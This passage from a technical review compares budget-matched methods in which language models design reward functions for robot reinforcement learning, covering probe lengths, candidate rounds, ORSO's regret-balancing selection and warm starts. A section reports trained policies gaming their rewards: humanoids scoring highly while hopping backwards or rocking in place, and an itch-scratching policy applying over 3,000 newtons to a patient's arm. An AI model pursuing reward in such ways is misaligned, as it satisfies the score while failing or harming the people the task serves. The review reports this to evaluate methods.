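The budget changed during development too. Configuration 22 scored 0.01 above RDA on a scale from 0 to 1, using 13.5 million steps per search. The final version, configuration 24 (ERA-U), scored 0.21 above RDA using 40 million. It also added the checkpoint rule and turned off early stopping, so the improvement can't be attributed to the checkpoint rule alone.

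### Testing on held-out tasks

To check whether ERA-U and ERA-S merely suited the tasks used to develop them, the researchers recalculated the ranking without the four tuning tasks, and then also without three others they had used during development. ERA-S and ERA-U still came first and second on the remaining 14 tasks.

This is good evidence that the changes help beyond the four tuning tasks, and it is a better test than most new methods get because it covers different robots and learning algorithms. But the researchers chose those four because they were the only Meta-World tasks that the published methods hadn't nearly solved. The remaining Meta-World tasks can therefore show little difference between the methods, so most of the evidence has to come from the other suites.

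A stricter check would also exclude the tasks used to test design choices. That would remove Hopper, Reacher and two window tasks, leaving ten. All methods reach the maximum on one of those, and the checkpoint rule has no effect on the four Assistax tasks.

Held-out tasks also can't show whether the result depends on the language model or the size of the search, because both stayed the same throughout. They don't reduce the resources used in development, but they make it more reasonable to count those resources as shared across future tasks.

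### Matched totals in Eureka and MLREF

Researchers matched the number of candidates in some comparisons well before BIRD. In the 2023 ablation described earlier, Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 rewards beat a single batch of 32. They also compared Eureka with the template-based method L2R. L2R tried 16 rewards per search and Eureka tried 80, but Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both had tried 16. Both experiments used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so they provide little evidence about how much today's models gain from revision. BIRD includes a larger comparison of many candidates with many rounds.

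MLREF, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps a pool of reward components and builds each new reward from the best of them. If a round makes the results too much worse, it goes back to the previous pool. The comparison matches total training runs across each whole procedure, with 81 (9 × 3 × 3) for MLREF and 80 each for Eureka and RF-Agent. MLREF returns the best of three executions, which is fair here because the total includes all three and the researchers retrain on the winning reward with new seeds.

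Liu and colleagues report that, on average, MLREF beat the better of the two other methods, Eureka and RF-Agent, by 25% on seven Isaac Gym tasks and by 6.6% on ten two-handed tasks. Recalculating the averages from the individual task scores gives the same figures, apart from rounding. MLREF's advantage is less clear on individual tasks, where Eureka had the highest score on eight of the 17, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three.

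Nearly all of the 25% comes from one task, Franka Cabinet, in which a robot arm opens a drawer. For the Isaac Gym tasks, Liu and colleagues normalize scores much as the Eureka study did, dividing by the gap between the human and sparse scores, which they take from Gao and colleagues. On Franka Cabinet, those scores are 0.11 and 0.04, so the divisor is 0.07. MLREF's score of 0.997 becomes 13.7, while no method scores above 2.6 on any other task.

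| Average over Isaac Gym tasks | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.13 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Each task limited to 3 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| Without Franka Cabinet | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

Ma and colleagues used the limit of 3 for their own average. With that limit, or without Franka Cabinet, Eureka comes first. MLREF did do better on Franka Cabinet, where its agents opened the drawer almost every time and Eureka's did so about 40% of the time. But success on one task doesn't show a general 25% improvement.

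MLREF's lead on the two-handed tasks is fragile too. Without Kettle, where Eureka's five runs varied widely, Eureka is slightly ahead, at 68.8% against 68.6%. Each method also produced only one final reward per task, so the published standard deviations measure variation from retraining on that reward, not variation between complete searches. Even with equal budgets, the experiment doesn't establish whether MLREF or Eureka is the better search method.

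### High scores and strange movements

All these comparisons depend on the score measuring what the designer wants. To test this, two members of the BIRD team watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had moved naturally. They didn't know which method had produced each clip.

The raters' completion ratings agreed well with each benchmark's scores on Meta-World (rank correlation 0.78), but less well on Assistax (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26). Of 67 clips of humanoids walking or crawling, nine earned at least 75% of the reward that HumanoidBench sets as its standard for success. The raters judged all nine unnatural.

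The learning algorithm wasn't the only cause of this. The researchers wrote two simple control programs, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. On Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

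The study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. However, the backward hopping and the force on the arm don't depend on the raters' judgment. A search that ranks candidates by such a reward can select this behavior, and a larger budget gives the search more chances to find it.

Changing the measure can also change which method looks better at the same budget. Lee and colleagues gave Eureka and RDA equal computation on four whole-body humanoid tasks. Their success rates were similar, but RDA's policies followed the instructions more closely. When instructed to push a package gently to a target, Eureka's robot threw it. The ratings of how well policies followed instructions may have favored RDA, because they came from a model that interprets video, the same kind of model RDA uses to select its rewards.

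Such models are also least accurate on the best policies. In the BIRD study, human ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of about 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale, for good and bad policies alike. The model's ratings were off by about 0.42 for high-scoring policies, almost twice as much as for weaker ones. The ratings are therefore least reliable when a search uses them to choose among its best candidates.

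## Dividing a fixed budget between trying rewards and training

Methods with the same total budget can still divide it differently. Because the total K·N_p + N_f is fixed, each episode spent on a probe run leaves one fewer for the final training run.

### Candidates, probe length and the final run

A fixed budget can't allow more candidate rewards, longer probes and a longer final run all at once. Trying more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, and longer probes make it more likely that the search picks it. A longer final run lets the agent learn more from the chosen reward.

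Suppose a designer has 4,500 episodes and a language model that writes rewards, 40% of which work and the rest of which fail completely. A probe on a working reward shows some success within 300 episodes 20% of the time, within 500 episodes 60%, and within 750 episodes 90%. The designer picks a reward whose probe showed success, or one at random if none did. With a working reward, the final policy succeeds in 50% of attempts after 1,500 episodes of training, 95% after 3,000 and 100% after 4,500.

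| Plan | Chance of picking a working reward | Success with a working reward | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probes, final run of 4,500 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 5 probes of 300, final run of 3,000 | 57% | 95% | 54% |
| 3 probes of 500, final run of 3,000 | 65% | 95% | 62% |
| 2 probes of 750, final run of 3,000 | 62% | 95% | 59% |
| 6 probes of 500, final run of 1,500 | 85% | 50% | 42% |

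With three probes of 500 episodes, each candidate reward has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance of both working and being detected. The chance of detecting at least one working reward is 1 − 0.76³, or 56%. Picking at random when all three probes find nothing adds another 9 percentage points to the chance of choosing a working reward. Five shorter probes test more rewards but miss most of the working ones. Six probes of 500 episodes usually find a working reward but leave the agent too few episodes to learn from it.

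The best plan depends on how often the candidate rewards work. If 95% of them did, training on an untested reward would give 95% success, slightly better than the 94% from three probes of 500. Designers rarely know these probabilities before they start, and the chance that a short probe reveals a good reward is especially hard to estimate.

### When a probe is too short

Wang and colleagues tested three probe lengths in their refinement loop, with three searches for each length and task.

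| Probe length | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 episodes | 67% | 49% | 3,900 |
| 500 episodes | 100% | 40% | 4,500 |
| 800 episodes | 98% | 100% | 5,400 |

The 67% on DoorKey-8×8 comes from two searches that worked and one that ended at 0%. On KeyCorridor, all three searches with 800-episode probes reached 100%. This is weak evidence, because refinement averaged about 50% on that task in reruns, and if each search had an even chance of working, all three would work one time in eight.

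The totals in the table assume that the final run stayed at 3,000 episodes, since the experimenters don't mention shortening it. On that assumption, the searches with the longest probes could use 900 more episodes than the standard ones. If the total were fixed at 4,500 episodes, three 800-episode probes would leave 2,100 for the final run. The experiment therefore suggests that longer probes guide the search better on KeyCorridor, but it doesn't test whether they are worth a shorter final run.

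Short probes can select the wrong reward when learning curves cross. Suppose agents trained on reward A reach 30% success after 300 episodes and never get past 40%. Agents trained on reward B are at 5% after 300 episodes and 20% after 500, but reach 95% after 1,500. A probe of 300 or 500 episodes will select A. Adding training seeds makes the probe scores less noisy but doesn't correct this error, because A really is better at that point. Only a longer probe can correct it.

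KeyCorridor probably has rewards like B. The longer one-shot runs gained 23.6 points there after episode 3,000, well after a 500-episode probe would have ended.

Wang and colleagues' loop uses probes to guide revisions rather than rank candidates, so a short probe can lead to a bad revision. An agent may already be collecting bonuses for the key and the door while it rarely completes the puzzle. The program then warns that the agent may be exploiting the reward, and the language model may remove bonuses that would have worked with more training. A longer probe gives the agent more time to start succeeding and a better chance of reaching the 95% success that ends the revisions.

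To choose a probe length, a designer can run a pilot that trains with each of a few rewards for the full length and records the scores along the way. They then look for the earliest point at which the ranking of the rewards matches the final one.

### Many candidates or many rounds

With the same number of candidates, a search can also try them all in one round, without feedback, or revise one reward many times. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested this with Eureka on the ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks. Each search had 80 candidates, split in ways that ranged from one round of 80 to 80 rounds of one. Every candidate trained for a million steps, regardless of the number of rounds.

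The researchers first compared the arrangements after 16 candidates. The arrangement made no clear difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst and more rounds did better. Feedback helps little when the first batch already contains a reward that solves the task.

The advantage of feedback was harder to see with all 80 candidates. On the three tasks with the most room for improvement, a single round of 80 scored 0.04 higher than five rounds of 16, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ten rounds of eight scored 0.05 higher. The confidence intervals for both differences include zero. With so many independent attempts, a language model may write a good reward without seeing how earlier ones performed.

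Changing the number of candidates from round to round made little difference either. One schedule had rounds of 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5 candidates, and another reversed the order. Neither schedule's average result over all ten tasks differed by more than 0.02 from that of ten rounds of eight or a single round of 80.

Results from the development of ERA-U, the benchmark's own method, suggest that the number of rounds can matter more when the budget is small and the tasks are hard. One early version used 24 training runs and scored 0.13 above RDA, the method it started from, on four difficult tasks. A version that limited the search to two rounds, of 16 and 8 candidates, scored 0.13 below RDA. The confidence intervals don't overlap, but each version had only three searches per task, and these were two of 24 configurations.

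Larger rounds have a practical advantage because their candidates can train in parallel. When arrangements score about the same for the same number of steps, a team with many machines should prefer fewer rounds.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of candidates per round when they tested RDA on two robot tasks. Going from one candidate to eight raised success from 20% to 100%. However, they didn't reduce the number of rounds to compensate, so the larger search used eight times as much interaction. Their result shows the benefit of a bigger search, but it doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget.

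### Moving the budget during training

So far, every candidate has received a probe of the same length. A search can save interaction by stopping bad candidates early and giving their share to better ones.

An older method called successive halving does this in stages. Suppose a designer trains agents on eight rewards for 500 episodes each, keeps the best four, and continues them to 1,000 episodes. The best two continue to 2,000 and the best one to 4,000. This takes 4,000 + 2,000 + 2,000 + 2,000 = 10,000 episodes, compared with 32,000 for training on all eight rewards to the end. The tuning program that Dierkes and colleagues used works similarly, but its runs triple in length at each stage. The weakness of this approach is that it can permanently drop a reward in the first stage because agents learn slowly from it at first.

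Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *ORSO*, describe a search that can return to a neglected reward. It keeps all its policies available and decides after each short stretch of training which one to train next:

1. GPT-4 writes a batch of 4, 8 or 16 rewards. A program runs each one briefly with random actions and replaces any that crash or produce invalid numbers.
2. Each reward gets its own untrained policy.
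3. A selection rule picks one reward. PPO trains that reward's policy for one turn, which is a hundredth of a normal training run, starting from where the policy last stopped.
4. The program measures the policy's task score and updates its record for that reward.
5. The selection and training steps repeat until one policy has had a full run's worth of training. GPT-4 then writes a new batch, half of it based on the best reward so far and half from scratch, and new policies start from zero. A new batch can also start earlier if every reward is doing much worse than the previous best.
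6. When the budget runs out, the search returns the policy with the highest task score and the reward that produced it.

No separate final run follows, because the winning policy is already trained. The budget therefore covers both choosing a reward and learning from it.

#### How the selection rule works

The rule that did best in the experiments, called regret balancing, comes from earlier work on choosing among learning algorithms. Regret is the gap between a policy's task score and the score of the best possible policy. A reward's total regret is the sum of these gaps over all its turns, and the rule tries to keep the totals roughly equal across rewards. A bad reward adds a lot of regret per turn, so it reaches the common level after a few turns and gets no more until the other totals catch up.

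Nobody knows the best possible score during a search, so the rule works with an estimate. For reward i, which has had nᵢ turns, the estimated total regret is

φᵢ = dᵢ·√nᵢ,

and the next turn goes to the reward with the smallest φ. The coefficient d starts at the same value for every reward, so at first the search simply rotates through the batch. After each turn, the program checks whether dᵢ is too small to explain the reward's results. It doubles dᵢ if

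average scoreᵢ + dᵢ/√nᵢ + marginᵢ < the highest value of (average scoreⱼ − marginⱼ) over all rewards j.

The margins allow for noise and shrink as a reward gets more turns. A reward's coefficient doubles only if a generous estimate for that reward is still below a cautious estimate for the best one. After one doubling, a reward gets another turn only when the others have had about four times as many turns as it has. After two doublings, the ratio is about 16. No reward in the batch is ruled out completely.

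Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits the interaction wasted on bad rewards. If the best reward's policy approaches the optimum quickly enough, every other reward's total regret can grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of turns given to the best reward. For example, if a bad reward's policy stays a fixed distance below the optimum, its number of turns can only about double when the best reward's number of turns quadruples.

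The proof assumes that, throughout training, one reward's total score is at least as high as any other's after the same number of turns, and that its average score keeps rising, however slowly. In the example with rewards A and B, neither meets these conditions, because A leads early and B leads later. The paper uses a similar pair of curves to show how a greedy search goes wrong, but its guarantee doesn't cover that case. The rule may still recover, since B keeps getting occasional turns. However, each average includes all of a reward's earlier scores, so B's average can stay below A's for some time after B's current policy has overtaken A's.

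#### What ORSO gained

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, running, and turning an object with a robot hand. The budgets were 5, 10 and 15 times the length of a normal training run. They mainly compared ORSO with a naive search that trains on each reward in turn for a full run, as Eureka does. With a batch of 16 rewards and a budget of five runs, the naive search can try at most five of them.

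At the largest budget, ORSO's average normalized task score was 56% higher than the naive search's. The way ORSO allocates turns may not account for all of that gain. The naive search had no check for invalid rewards, so some of its batches contained many useless ones, and the two searches also generated their later batches differently.

Using a selection rule mattered more than which rule it was. One simple rule gives each reward five turns, 5% of a normal run in total, and then trains only on the reward with the best average. Another usually picks the reward with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. Both clearly beat the naive search, so much of the saving apparently comes from stopping training early on obviously bad rewards.

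A test on Ant, the walking robot, comes closer to isolating the effect of how the budget is divided. The search chose from a fixed list of 48 or 96 rewards, with a budget of 15 normal training runs. Split equally among 96 rewards, that budget gives each less than a sixth of a run. Regret balancing reliably found a good reward, while the equal split gave each reward too little training and the greedier rules depended more on luck. The researchers also trained fully on all 96 rewards, with five seeds each. Average scores ranged from 0 to 10.2, with 15 rewards below 1 and 16 above 9. Since one in six rewards scored close to the best, the search could succeed without finding the best one.

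ORSO also beat the human-written rewards on average when its budget was 10 or 15 runs, but this comparison doesn't match total budgets. The paper defines one unit of budget as the length of training used for its baselines, so each policy trained on the human reward apparently got a single run. ORSO therefore used 10 or 15 times as much interaction, not counting whatever the human designers had used to develop their rewards. As in the Eureka comparison, the PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which gives those rewards an advantage.

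Longer training of the winning policy can't explain ORSO's lead, because the search starts a new batch once any policy has had one full run. But ORSO kept the best policy from many attempts. A budget-matched control could train 15 policies on the human reward with different seeds and keep the best, or train one policy for 15 times as long. To test the language model's contribution, ORSO could also divide the same budget among 15 versions of the human reward with different weights.

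The paper also reports that ORSO needs up to eight times less computation, measured by the number of GPUs required to match the human reward's score in a given time. On some tasks, the naive search needed as many as eight GPUs in parallel to reach that score as quickly as ORSO did on one. These times are estimates based on how long one training iteration takes.

A search can also vary how much tuning each reward gets. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, have a language model write several rewards and drop near-duplicates before any training. A separate program then tunes the weights of each remaining reward in trial runs. Unusual rewards, with components few other drafts share, are supposed to get more trials because they may contain a useful new idea. The published pseudocode appears to give them fewer, since it divides the number of trials by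 the measure of unusualness.

### Restarting or continuing the winner

ORSO's winning policy keeps everything it learned during the search. Wang and colleagues discard their probe policies and start the final run from scratch, which they acknowledge wastes computation.

The difference is easy to calculate. Wang (2026), in *Revelation Control*, a study of fine-tuning language models by a different Wang, derives it for any choice among m options. Suppose a search probes m rewards for c episodes each, and the final policy needs H episodes of training. If training starts again from scratch, the total is

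mc + H.

If the winner continues from the end of its probe, it needs only H − h more episodes after a probe of length h. The total is then

mh + (H − h) = H + (m − 1)h.

If final training continues from the winning probe, only the losing probes add to the number of episodes needed. With three probes of 500 episodes each and a final policy trained for 3,000 episodes, continuing takes 4,000 episodes in total, because the winning probe's 500 count toward the 3,000. Restarting takes 4,500.

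The saving can also pay for longer probes. Setting the two totals equal gives

h = c·m/(m − 1).

Continuing the winner's training run helps small searches most. With two rewards, the probes can be twice as long for the same total number of episodes. With three, they can grow from 500 episodes to 750, close to the length that worked best in the KeyCorridor test. With 16 rewards, the probes can be only about 7% longer, and with 80 about 1%, because nearly all the probe episodes go to rewards that aren't selected. Larger searches save more by stopping bad candidates early.

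This calculation applies directly to a search that selects among finished rewards, such as best-of-3. In the refinement loop, the language model may revise the reward after the last probe, in which case the policy from that probe was trained on an earlier version. Continuing to train that policy means switching rewards partway through training.

The choice also depends on what the search is for. A user who needs one working policy should normally continue training the winning agent. A researcher who wants to measure how well the reward works still has to reserve part of the budget for training new agents from scratch.

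### Passing policies and data between rewards

A warm start initializes the policy for a new reward from one trained on an earlier reward. Lee and colleagues' method can do this in every round. ROSKA, introduced in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024), builds its search around warm starts. GPT-4o writes six rewards per round, and from the second round on, each new policy starts as a blend of the best earlier policy and a random network. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, ROSKA chooses the proportions by trying several blends in short training runs, which also count toward the budget.

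The best policy of each round then trains for another 2,500 epochs. If it beats the best policy from earlier rounds, the next round starts from it and its reward. The blend includes a random part because a fully trained policy may repeat its old behavior and never explore what the new reward encourages. The blend is only partly random because a fresh network has to relearn everything.

Warm starts have shown only a small measured benefit in reward design so far. When Lee and colleagues added them to Eureka, success rose from 50% to 55% on their two test tasks, with three seeds per task. In the benchmark's test of 30 design choices, warm starts were not among the four that clearly helped.

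In LaRes, agents trained on different rewards learn from a shared store of experience, and Thompson sampling determines which agent acts next. This method keeps a range of plausible values for each agent's performance, draws a random value from each range, and has the agent with the highest draw collect data. Good agents act most often, but an agent with few results still gets chances because its range is wide. From time to time, the language model rewrites the weaker rewards based on the best one, and their agents restart as copies of the best agent.

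Adding a reward to such a search takes more computation, because another agent has to learn from the shared data, but the reward doesn't need its own set of environment steps. Using more computation to save steps can be very worthwhile on a physical robot, where steps are scarce.

#### What inherited training hides

Sharing policies and data makes a search more efficient but makes it harder to judge each reward by its score. Suppose the best policy after four rounds succeeds 85% of the time. In the fifth round, training that policy further on a new reward raises its success rate to 88%. The new reward may have contributed only three points, and an agent trained on it from scratch might learn nothing. Scores can therefore rise from round to round because training accumulates, even if the rewards aren't improving.

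Candidates that start from the same policy can still be compared with each other. The comparison shows which reward best improves that policy, so it can favor rewards that refine existing behavior over rewards that teach the task. For example, a speed bonus may help a robot that can already walk but be useless for one that keeps falling over.

Shared data can mislead in a similar way. On a task like DoorKey, an agent whose reward gives no bonus for the key might never find the key alone. In a shared search, it can learn from episodes in which other agents opened the door and reached the goal. Its reward then looks adequate, although a new agent trained with the same reward would fail if it had to collect its own data.

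Two controls help to separate the effect of the final reward from that of the policy inherited from earlier rounds. A researcher can train new agents from scratch on the final reward, with new seeds and for as many steps as the winning policy accumulated over all rounds. This tests whether agents can learn the task from that reward alone. The researcher can also take the policy that the last round started from and continue training it on the old reward for as many steps as the last round used. If it improves as much as it did on the new reward, the new reward added nothing.

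Inherited training can also affect comparisons between search methods. In the benchmark, RDA, ERA-U and ERA-S use warm starts, while Eureka and the other methods train every policy from scratch. On most tasks, a full search uses 40 million steps with all these methods except CARD, which uses about a tenth as many. By the fifth round, however, a policy with warm starts can have had five million steps of training, while one in Eureka has had one million. The extra training could account for part of ERA-S's lead over REvolve, but it can't explain why ERA-U beat RDA, since both start their policies the same way.
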